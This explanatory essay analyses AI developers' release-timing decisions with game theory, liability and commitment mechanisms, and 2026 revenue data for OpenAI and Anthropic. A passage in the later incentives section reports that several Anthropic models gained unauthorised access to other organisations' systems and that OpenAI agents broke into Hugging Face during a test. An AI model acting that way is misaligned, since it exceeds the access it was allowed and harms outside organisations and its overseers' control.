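# Strategic behaviour of AI developers in early and later deployment

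## The players, the stages of deployment and the terms of the games

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. After training a model, a lab must decide who may use it and when. It can keep the model inside the company, give access to a few partners, sell to everyone, or hold the model back for more testing. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) identifies similar options (withholding, staged access or immediate release) when he works out the best combination of timing and legal liability.

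A rival with a similar model faces the same decision at about the same time, and each company's earnings depend on what the other does. So economists study the decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

### Early and late

People use "early" and "late" for quite separate things here, and a good deal of confusion follows.

"Early" and "later" deployment can refer to the release stages of a single model. The usual sequence starts with internal deployment, when only the company that built the model uses it. A limited release then gives access to selected outside users, and a general release opens the model to any paying customer or member of the public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a spectrum of openness that runs from staged access through hosted services and downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a model)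 to fully open systems. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw them as it could shut down a hosted service.

The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that many developers' safety policies concentrated on "pre-deployment testing", meaning tests before public release. By then, the company's staff may have worked with the model for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them.

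"Early" can also mean first to market, ahead of a rival. This sense depends on the order in which companies release their models, regardless of a model's age. The companies compete for a first-mover advantage, the extra market share or profit that a company keeps because it released first.

The word can also refer to the development stage of the whole field, which moves from early to later when AI starts to speed up AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate research and development, so the field has at least begun this transition.

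An invented example shows how these meanings can differ. A company called Alder finishes a model in January, and its engineers start using it at once. In March, Alder opens the model to thirty outside organisations, most of them security firms. A rival, Birch, finishes a comparable model in April and puts it on general sale in May. Alder's general release comes in August. Alder was therefore the first to finish a model, use it internally and give outsiders access, but it reached the open market three months after Birch.

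Whether that hurt Alder depends on the development stage. If models help researchers little, Alder gave up some sales in return for extra testing. If models already do much of the research, Alder's engineers spent seven months using this model to build the next one. For the first two of those months, Birch could not see what they had. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) call such an interval a deployment lag in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a mathematical model of two firms that choose how fast to develop.

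### Who takes part, and what they want

Rival developers want profit and a strong position. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and its own capability has the larger effect. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at OpenAI, make the simplifying assumption that companies seek only profit, as a kind of worst case. They do not find it plausible, because the people who run and staff these companies care about what their products do. But concern alone may not change what a company does. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who see a race they cannot safely slow on their own and are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions for restraint.

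Customers want a useful model, and some of them also need to defend what they do with it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the examples of a hospital answering to a patient, a bank to a regulator and a ministry to a parliament. The paper argues that a developer that can show who checked its system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome will sell first, so caution becomes a selling point. It concedes that this happens only if buyers ask these questions and act on the answers. Askell and colleagues raise the further problem that most customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and so will not pay less for a risky one.

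Investors want growth soon. World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a September 2026 commentary in a Chinese-language newspaper, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that the stock market fell sharply in response to talk of slowing down. This is an opinion column, and share prices can fall for many reasons, but a company about to sell shares would plausibly feel the pressure it describes.

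Governments can write the rules on liability and release, but they are also competitors. World Journal reports that President Trump insists American development cannot stop without handing the lead to China, while Chinese officials have dismissed calls for a slowdown as a delaying tactic by American companies. Xi Jinping nevertheless spoke in July of the risk of losing control of AI. A government that worries about losing both the lead and control of AI may well want every company to be careful and its own companies to be ahead.

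The players also include people who use a model to attack computer systems and people who defend those systems. For both groups, the order of access matters more than the date. Attackers want access at least as early as defenders. Defenders want a head start because they must build and test a repair, whereas an attacker needs only a working exploit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model with a developer, a defender and an attacker, and concludes that the defender's welfare depends on the gap in AI capability between defender and attacker, not on the absolute level.

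### One game with two sets of payoffs

In a simplified version of the game, two developers, Alder and Birch, each have a finished model and choose whether to release it or wait. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. The numbers here are invented, and Alder's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Birch waits | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
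| **Alder waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch waits, Alder gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If Birch releases, Alder gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. Releasing is better for Alder whatever Birch does, which makes it a dominant strategy. Birch reasons the same way, so both release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two accomplices. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. When the companies' choice is about safety, people often call the result a race to the bottom.

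The game changes if releasing alone yields 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers hesitate to buy a model that no other company has matched or checked. If Birch waits, Alder now prefers to wait too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If Birch releases, Alder still prefers to release, since 2 is more than 1. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma; the older name is a stag hunt.

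The gap between 4 and 2.5 may look like a detail, but it decides whether talking helps. Suppose that Alder believes that Birch will wait with probability *p*. Askell and colleagues compare the expected value of each choice, and with the lower number the comparison goes like this:

- Waiting gives 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
- Releasing gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*.

Waiting is better once *p* is above two thirds. If Alder's *p* starts at one half, an outside inspector, a published test record or a few years of kept promises could raise it above that threshold. A rumour that Birch is about to launch can lower it again and cause the release that both companies feared.

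With the original 4, releasing gives Alder 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, and waiting gives 1 + 2*p*, so releasing is better by 1 at every value of *p*. Even if Alder were certain that Birch would wait, it would still do better to release and collect the 4. Because this is a prisoner's dilemma, only a change in the payoffs, not reassurance, can make waiting the better choice.

### Ways of changing the payoffs

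Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm that one causes, is an obvious way to change these payoffs. Suppose that each release does expected harm worth 2 to people outside both companies. If neither company pays, the harm is a negative externality, a cost that falls on third parties, and the table does not include it. If each company must pay 0.5 for a release, releasing still dominates, with 3.5 against 3 and 1.5 against 1. If it must pay more than 1, waiting becomes dominant. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also model release timing with a company that bears only part of the harm as liability, and the rest is the externality.

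This remedy is limited because, as Askell and colleagues note, a large enough disaster could cause more harm than any company or insurer can pay for, which weakens the incentive where the stakes are highest.

A disaster that would ruin the companies too deters a company from releasing only if it expects the other to wait, so liability law may still be needed. If we subtract 1.5 from both companies' payoffs in every cell of the original table where at least one of them releases, assuming that a second release adds no further risk, releasing alone gives 2.5 and no longer beats waiting together. But if Alder expects Birch to release, it gets −0.5 from waiting and 0.5 from releasing. Releasing is still better by 1, as before, because Alder bears the shared cost either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result for a race to be first, where a cost that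 all players bear alike cancels because it enters every payoff identically, whereas a sufficiently large private liability does not cancel. Fear of a common disaster can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but it cannot by itself give the companies reason to trust each other to wait.

A commitment is a step by which a player makes its later choices hard or impossible to reverse, so that others can rely on them. Port, in *TI-arendajad seisavad klassikalise vangide dilemma ees*, a commentary for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, suggests that developers might leave a large deposit with an independent legal intermediary, who would hand it to the other side if its owner crossed an agreed line. If each company in the original game deposits 1.5, a company that releases alone gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the company that waited gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If both release, they swap deposits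 and each is left with 2. Waiting is now the better choice whatever the other company does. Any deposit above 1 has this effect, provided the intermediary can tell when a company has crossed the line, which is much harder for a model in internal use than for a public launch.

Repeating the game can also give companies some reason to wait. Suppose that Alder and Birch play the original game with every new generation of models, and that each responds to the other's release by releasing in every later round. A company that releases while the other waits then gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains 1 now but loses 1 in each later round, so it will wait if it values all the later rounds together more than the present one. The stage of development matters because, as Askell and colleagues observe, very rapid progress could make the contest more like a game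 that the companies play only once. A company that expects to be far ahead after the next model has little reason to fear its rival's response in the following round.

### Which game is it?

Commentators mostly describe competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement in the industry that progress may soon require a slowdown that no company can risk starting alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds to the popular version of this reasoning, that if we do not build it, they will, and that would be worse.

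*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects that picture. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The paper argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner gains, that speed raises the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. On this view, the 4 in the table is too high. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly arrives at a trust dilemma because of the dangers of superintelligent AI, but its players are states whose survival is at stake. A company choosing a launch date may see a much smaller danger and a much surer profit, so the conclusion does not necessarily apply to companies.

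*Beware delaying public deployment* also disputes an assumption that both sides share, that waiting is the cooperative move. It tentatively argues that public deployment looks good on most people's beliefs and values, unless one focuses narrowly on human misuse over weeks or months, and it counts extreme concentration of power among the dangers of delay. If that is right, waiting together, with its payoff of 3, may be a good outcome for Alder and Birch but a poor one for everybody else.

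The more formal work derives the type of game instead of assuming it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends on the hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. The model compares racing at full speed with pacing, which means holding development to the speed at which safety measures advance. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint by two evenly matched firms is not. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. Choi and colleagues find a similar split in the timing of release. Premature release by both companies is sometimes the only equilibrium and sometimes one of several, a case they call "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. Which case applies depends partly on how likely the technology is to be unsafe and partly on how much advantage a company keeps from having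 been first.

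## What a developer gains from early and from later deployment

A mathematical model of release timing represents the advantage of being first as a number. The sources of that advantage in the market change as a company grows. Anthropic's sales rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026), then reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

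A company with sales of $41 million cannot cover its costs from what customers pay. It releases a model largely to find out what people ask for and where the model fails, and to earn the reputation that persuades investors to pay for the next one. By 2026, Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its running costs. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company's spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. A company in that position loses income it had already planned to spend if a release is late or disappointing.

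A single model goes through a shorter version of the same change. Its first weeks on sale bring attention, trial users and many bug reports. After some months, most of its value comes from customers who have built it into their work and keep paying. The developer also has more to lose by then, because a fault in a widely used model can harm more people, who can sue.

### Where the advantage comes from

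Choi and colleagues list user data among several possible sources of first-mover advantage. Users make requests, correct the model's answers and show which answers they prefer. The developer trains the model further on this data, and the improved model attracts more users, who supply more data. Rare and specialised requests matter most, because a developer can hardly anticipate them all. Choi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that good public text may become scarce, which would make a company's private store of conversations more valuable.

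Switching costs, by contrast, protect a company even if its model stops improving. An assistant is hard to replace once it has learned a customer's habits and preferences, or once the customer's other software depends on it. Suppose a law firm pays Alder $100,000 a year, and Birch offers an equally good model for $80,000. Moving would cost the firm $50,000 in staff time and rewritten software. If Birch stays cheaper for three years, the firm saves $60,000 and should move. If Alder is likely to match the price within a year, the firm saves only $20,000 and should stay. When companies keep overtaking one another, a rival's advantage may be too brief to justify switching, which can protect whichever company already has the customers. That gives Alder a reason to sign up the law firm early, even at a low price or with a model that is not quite ready.

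A company can get ahead by using better models internally, even if it has no customers. Its researchers use their best model to write code and run experiments, so they finish the next model sooner, and that model speeds up their work again. Choi and colleagues, drawing on work by Korinek and Vipra, call this an intelligence feedback loop and suggest that it could keep widening the leader's advantage over its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi examines the company's prospectus closely and concludes that this loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

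A company must finish a model first to gain from this loop, but it does not have to release the model, so the loop is no reason to release early. It may even be a reason to wait, because chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time.

All these leads are worth more if each generation of models costs far more than the last, because the market can then support fewer developers each time. A company with a large income from its current model is more likely to be able to pay for the next.

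### How long it lasts

Hagiu and Wright (2025), cited by Choi and colleagues, argue that the data loop can be weak when rivals can obtain the same data, or when a model soon learns most of what it can from the data.

An invented example shows how the second condition works. Suppose a model's failure rate on rare requests is 2%, however much it has learned, plus 8% divided by the number of user corrections, in millions, used to train it. Alder released first and always has four times as many corrections as Birch. With 4 million corrections against 1 million, Alder's model fails 4% of the time and Birch's 10%, a difference any customer would notice. With 40 million against 10 million, the rates are 2.2% and 2.8%. Alder's lead has grown from 3 million corrections to 30 million, but it now gives Alder almost no advantage. The loop would stay strong if models kept taking on new kinds of work,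 where the first few million corrections still improve them a lot. This seems to have happened in recent years, so the argument does not rule out data loops altogether.

The other condition concerns who gets the data. If a firm sends its work to both Alder and Birch, both can learn from it, but a supplier learns nothing from a firm that forbids training on its data, however much that firm pays.

The best evidence that switching costs lock customers in is how much Anthropic's existing customers spend. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who left. But a booming market could produce that figure without any lock-in, since the rate includes spending by customers who are free to leave. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based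 charges, and Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, note that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. Customers move to new models quickly, but many may be moving from one Claude model to the next, which is easier than changing supplier, so the figure does not prove that they would leave for a rival. It does mean that a developer will earn little this year if its newest model is from last year.

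No company has kept the lead for long. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, then recovered with new models and steep price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September but then stalled, in large part because of the weak reception of GPT-6.2, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a report from The Wall Street Journal. By early December, Google's new Neon model was taking market share, according to OpenRouter data cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

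Open models, which anyone can download, limit every leader's advantage. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that they trail closed models by only about four months. If Alder's new model has a four-month lead over every free alternative, and Alder spends six of those roughly 17 weeks on extra tests, it loses about a third of the time in which it can charge a premium. With a two-year lead, it would lose about 6%. Each week of waiting costs the same in both cases, but a company that must earn back its training costs in 17 weeks can spare fewer weeks for testing.

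That calculation assumes the followers start catching up when Alder finishes its model. If they catch up mainly by studying the released model, for instance by training their own models on its answers, they start at release. Alder's income then arrives six weeks later, but Alder still gets its full 17 weeks.

Prices fall quickly too. The price of processing text fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar reported by Yeni Şafak. The figures may compare models of different quality, so the price of a given level of ability could have fallen by more or less. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July. A Morningstar analyst argues that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its present pace. Usage would have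 to grow tenfold to offset such a cut.

Customers will still pay much more for the best model. At Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic nevertheless received nearly two thirds of the money spent there.

Customers seem to favour whichever developer has the best model now, and having been first last year seems to give a developer little advantage. The reason to release early is therefore mostly to earn income over the next few months, and much less to gain a permanent share of the market. This conclusion does not extend to the intelligence feedback loop, because sales figures cannot show whether a lead inside the company is growing.

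### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's newest figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which takes them from an amended prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI is still privately held and publishes no full accounts. Its revenue figure comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times, and its operating loss from another unnamed source cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

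| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Basis of the figures | unnamed sources, no published accounts | company filing; quarterly figures are normally unaudited |

The two companies have also calculated revenue differently in the past, so the gap between them is less exact than it looks.

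People often quote annualised revenue instead, which scales a recent period's income up to a full year. Forlini points out that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI's finance chief said on the record that the company's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter.

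The companies also have different customers. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of those who use it each week, PYMNTS reports. That implies close to 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom provide data and advertising income but don't subscribe. Anthropic depends more on businesses. More than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. A few worried buyers could therefore do far more harm to Anthropic than a few ChatGPT subscribers could do to OpenAI.

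Neither company is short of money for now. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before selling any shares to the public. OpenAI reports more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and, according to a press report that Forlini cites, expects to use up $45 billion this year. But it has struggled to complete its latest funding round of $20 billion, even after lowering its target valuation.

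Developers are under pressure to grow fast because they cannot otherwise pay for what they have committed to buy. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over many years and Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, but under others it must pay whether or not it uses the computers. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

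Computing power is scarce, and each company must divide what it has between customers and research. Anthropic told investors that it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers properly if it fails to obtain enough computing power or allocates it badly. A company that delays the release of a finished model can use the chips that would have served it to customers for safety tests, or to build the next model faster. How the delay affects safety depends partly on that choice.

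### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The price opened at $111.50 and closed just above $97, 17% over the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). It later fell below $83, then rose to 45% above the offer price by early December.

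A company listed in the United States must publish audited accounts every year and further accounts every quarter, and must promptly report certain major events. Shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic therefore has a stronger legal reason than before to be open about serious risks. It must also show the public every quarter how fast it is growing.

The listing did not oblige Anthropic to put profit first. Anthropic's original prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each consideration should get, so directors could defend either a delay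 or a launch.

Outside shareholders will find it hard to force the company's decision on when to deploy. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. Thezvi is less reassured by the trust because he thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it. The arrangement protects cautious managers from impatient shareholders, but it would equally protect reckless managers from shareholder pressure.

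Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the wealth of employees who own shares. Scripps News reports that soon after the listing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays".

If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would be roughly $25 billion next quarter. If holding back new models for six weeks delayed all of that growth by as long, it would be about $21 billion. This $4 billion loss is likely an overestimate, because growth probably depends on more than new models. Anthropic's reserves could cover the loss either way, although the damage to its share price might be much greater.

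### Which incentives favour caution

Liability gives a company reason to be cautious as long as it can pay for the harm it causes. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The suit may fail, but defending it costs money, and a wealthy listed company is a more attractive target than a start-up. The incentive weakens for the worst disasters, as Askell and colleagues argued in general terms. Anthropic now makes much the same point about itself. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

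A developer cannot always count on caution to improve its reputation with business customers. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it listed such behaviour among the threats to its brand and business, which gives it a commercial reason to test models well. But its restrictions on use can also put buyers off. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports the company's warning that the dispute may lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Government contracts bring in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, so most of the revenue it could lose comes from customers who are not involved in the dispute.

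The need for growth mostly works against caution. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to rivals without them. It also warned that using AI to speed up its own research may advance its models faster than its safety work can keep up, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). If more than 80% of revenue comes from models under six months old, a company that falls a generation behind will soon lose revenue.

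Sales in 2026 offer crude evidence that disappointing models have so far hurt developers' sales more than safety incidents have. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, but OpenAI's revenue still rose by nearly half that quarter. Its revenue stopped growing after GPT-6.2, a model that many users found disappointing. Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter in which it disclosed its own break-ins, but thezvi attributes that to unpopular models, a strong rival and customers' objections to how long it keeps their data. Sales might have grown faster without the incidents, and a worse one could change buyers' minds.

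## Releasing first or waiting: a two-period model

A company with a finished model can learn whether it is safe by testing it in private, by releasing it and seeing what happens, or by letting a rival release something similar first. Choi and colleagues built their model of release timing around these possibilities. Their working paper simplifies a great deal, but it derives the kind of payoffs that were assumed in the simple game between Alder and Birch.

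In the first of two periods, a company either releases its model or holds it back and tests it. In the second, it decides again, using what it has learned. A safe model earns its owner a profit of 1 in every period in which the owner has the market to itself. An unsafe model causes a disaster as soon as the company releases it, and the company must pay damages. The company then withdraws the model, which stops the harm.

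| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the technology is unsafe | 0.4 |
| *L* | liability: what the company pays after a disaster, measured against one period's profit | 2 |
| *d* | weight of the second period relative to the first | 1 |
| *q* | precision of testing: the chance that tests expose an unsafe model | varies |
| *c* | correlation between the two companies' risks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 or 1 |
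| *k* | share of the second-period market that a first mover keeps, between ½ and 1 | varies |

The values in the last column only keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates for any real model.

### One company

Suppose that Alder has no rival. If it releases at once, its expected payoff in the first period is *E* = (1 − *p*) − *pL* = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. But it also learns whether its model is safe. If the model is safe, Alder earns another 1 in the second period, and if not, Alder stops selling it. This adds 0.6 to the expected payoff, so releasing at once is worth 0.4 in all. A company can therefore have good reason to release a model that it expects to lose money on at first, because it learns from the release whether to keep selling the model.

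If Alder tests first, it earns nothing in the first period. The tests never flag a safe model, but they miss an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*. Alder releases in the second period only if the tests find nothing, so waiting is worth *d*[(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *q*)*L*], or 0.6 − 0.8(1 − *q*) here. If the tests catch half of all unsafe models, waiting is worth 0.2, and Alder should release at once. If they catch 90%, waiting is worth 0.52, and Alder should wait. The two choices are worth the same at *q* = 0.75.

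The decision also depends on how risky the technology is. With 90% precise tests, Alder would release at once if *p* were below about 0.36, test first if *p* were between 0.36 and 0.83, and give up on the model if *p* were higher. When *q* is below *d*/(1 + *d*), which is one half here, the tests are too poor for testing first to be the best choice, so a company either releases at once or never does.

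Alder's interest differs from society's because customers also gain from a safe model, and because a disaster may do more harm to other people than Alder has to pay for. Choi and colleagues show that the two interests agree when liability equals the total harm divided by 1 plus the customers' gain per unit of profit. Suppose that customers gain 2 for every 1 of profit, and that a disaster does a total harm of 6. The right liability is then 6/(1 + 2) = 2. Alder receives a third of the total benefit and pays for a third of the total harm, so it ranks its options as society would.

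Lower liability makes Alder release too readily, but making it pay for all of the harm makes it too cautious. Suppose that *L* is 6 and that the tests catch 70% of unsafe models. Society would gain 1.2 from an immediate release and 1.08 from testing first. Alder would expect to lose 1.2 by releasing immediately and 0.12 by testing first, so it would never release. The right liability rises with the harm, up to the limit of what a company can pay.

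### Two companies with perfect tests

Now Birch has a similar model ready. When both companies' models are available, they split the market equally, and each company bears half the loss its own model would have caused if it had served everyone. If only Alder releases in the first period and its model proves safe, Alder keeps the share *k* of the market when Birch enters in the second period.

The companies' risks are related because they build their models in similar ways, often from the same kinds of data. With *p* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5, there is a 48% chance that both models are safe and a 28% chance that both are unsafe. There is a 12% chance that only Alder's is safe and a 12% chance that only Birch's is. If the risks were unrelated, both models would be safe only 36% of the time.

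Suppose also that the tests are perfect (*q* = 1), so releasing early teaches a company nothing it would not learn by waiting. If both wait, each expects to earn 0.36, made up of 0.48 × ½ from sharing the market and 0.12 from having it alone. If both release early, each also bears half of the first-period loss, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 to 0.26. The value of *k* affects payoffs only when one company releases before the other.

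| First mover's share, *k* | Releasing alone | Waiting alone | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.208 | 0.312 | both wait |
| 0.8 | 0.304 | 0.216 | both wait, or both release |
| 0.95 | 0.376 | 0.144 | both release |

At *k* = 0.6, Alder prefers to wait whatever Birch does. Waiting gives it 0.36 rather than 0.208 if Birch waits, and 0.312 rather than 0.26 if Birch releases. At *k* = 0.8, Alder still prefers to wait if it expects Birch to wait (0.36 against 0.304), but it does better to release if it expects Birch to release (0.26 against 0.216). At *k* = 0.95, releasing is better in both cases.

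A short formula gives the same answers. The gain from preemption, meaning what a company wins by getting ahead of its rival, is

*M* = *d*(1 − *p*)(1 − *p* + *cp*)(*k* − ½).

The product of the two middle factors is the chance that both models are safe, so here *M* = 0.48(*k* − ½). If Birch waits, releasing early changes Alder's payoff by *E* + *M*. If Birch releases early, the change is *E*/2 + *M*, because Alder then serves only half of the market during the risky first period. When *E* is −0.2, both companies are certain to release early if *M* is above 0.2, which requires *k* to be above about 0.92. There are two equilibria when *k* is between about 0.71 and 0.92, and both companies wait when *k* is below that range.

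Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom when both companies release in the first period even though their combined profit would be highest if neither did. In the example, the companies earn a total of 0.72 if both wait. If either or both release early, the total is 0.52 at every value of *k*. A larger first-mover advantage therefore only increases the faster company's share, but that is enough to make each company release early.

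Similar technology makes the race more likely. Alder's head start is worth something only if Birch will also have a safe model to sell, and the more alike the two models are, the more likely Birch's is to be safe if Alder's is. At *k* = 0.9, *M* is 0.144 when the risks are unrelated, which gives two equilibria, and 0.24 when they are identical, which makes early release certain.

The weight of the second period matters as much as the first mover's share, because *M* depends on the two multiplied together. If the second period counted five times as much as the first, a share of only 60% would raise *M* to 0.24 and start a race. So a small lead that lasts for years can have the same effect as a large lead that lasts for months. Developers' sales suggest that leads in this market have been short, which weakens the incentive to release early.

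All of this assumes that *E* is negative, so that an early release loses money on average in its first period. When *E* is positive, releasing immediately is best for the companies both individually and jointly, so competition does not affect the timing. If *p* were 1%, liability would have to exceed 99 times the first period's profit for *E* to be negative. A developer that thinks its model is probably fine, and knows that no court could make it pay that much, will release early with or without a rival. Society may still be worse off, but the cause would then be low liability, and persuading the companies to coordinate would not help.

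### Waiting for a rival to find out

Competition can also make companies release too late for their own good, because each hopes to free-ride on a rival's earlier release, which would reveal whether the technology is safe.

The problem is clearest when the two models carry exactly the same risk (*c* = 1) and tests are imperfect. In one such case, *q* = 0.8, the first mover's share is only 55%, and the other values are as before.

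| | Birch waits | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | 0.156, 0.156 | 0.27, 0.13 |
| **Alder releases** | 0.13, 0.27 | 0.20, 0.20 |

If Birch releases and Alder waits, Alder finds out for certain whether its own model is safe. It enters only if the model is safe, which has a 60% chance, and takes 45% of the market, so it expects 0.27. If both wait, each must rely on tests that miss a fifth of unsafe models, and expects only 0.156. Each developer does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait, although each would have earned 0.20 if both had released. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, except that releasing is now the cooperative choice.

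This result requires a weak first-mover advantage and mediocre tests. If *k* were 0.8, releasing alone would be worth 0.28 and waiting alone 0.12, so both companies would release and earn 0.20 each. If the tests caught 95% of unsafe models, both companies would wait, earn about 0.26 each, and have no reason to regret it.

The companies could also share their test results, which are private in the model. Suppose Alder and Birch agreed to release only if both sets of tests came back clean. If the tests miss faults independently, an unsafe model would pass both sets only 4% of the time. Each company's expected payoff would then be 0.284, higher than in any cell of the table. Real tests probably miss some of the same faults, so the true gain would be smaller.

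When the companies' risks are only partly alike, a rival's disaster is weaker evidence that a company's own model is unsafe, and a clean result from good tests can outweigh it. Suppose that *c* is 0.5 again and that Birch has tested its model and found nothing. If its tests are 80% precise, the chance that its model is unsafe falls to about 12%. If Alder's model then causes a disaster, that chance rises to 32%. Birch would now have the market to itself and would break even at a one-third chance, so it still releases. With 70% precise tests, the chance after the disaster would be 41%, and Birch would stay out. A company with good tests of its own therefore has less to gain by letting its rival release first.

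Choi and colleagues also find a reason to wait that does not depend on learning. If a rival is likely to fail, a company that waits may end up with the whole market.

In the general case, *d* and *L* are set to 1 and the other parameters vary. As the technology gets riskier, too little early release replaces a race to the bottom as the typical problem. At *p* = 0.6, for instance, a race is possible if the first mover keeps more than 75% of the market, but if it keeps less, the companies may release too late. When *p* is above about 0.73, neither company releases in the first period, which is also what they would have agreed to do.

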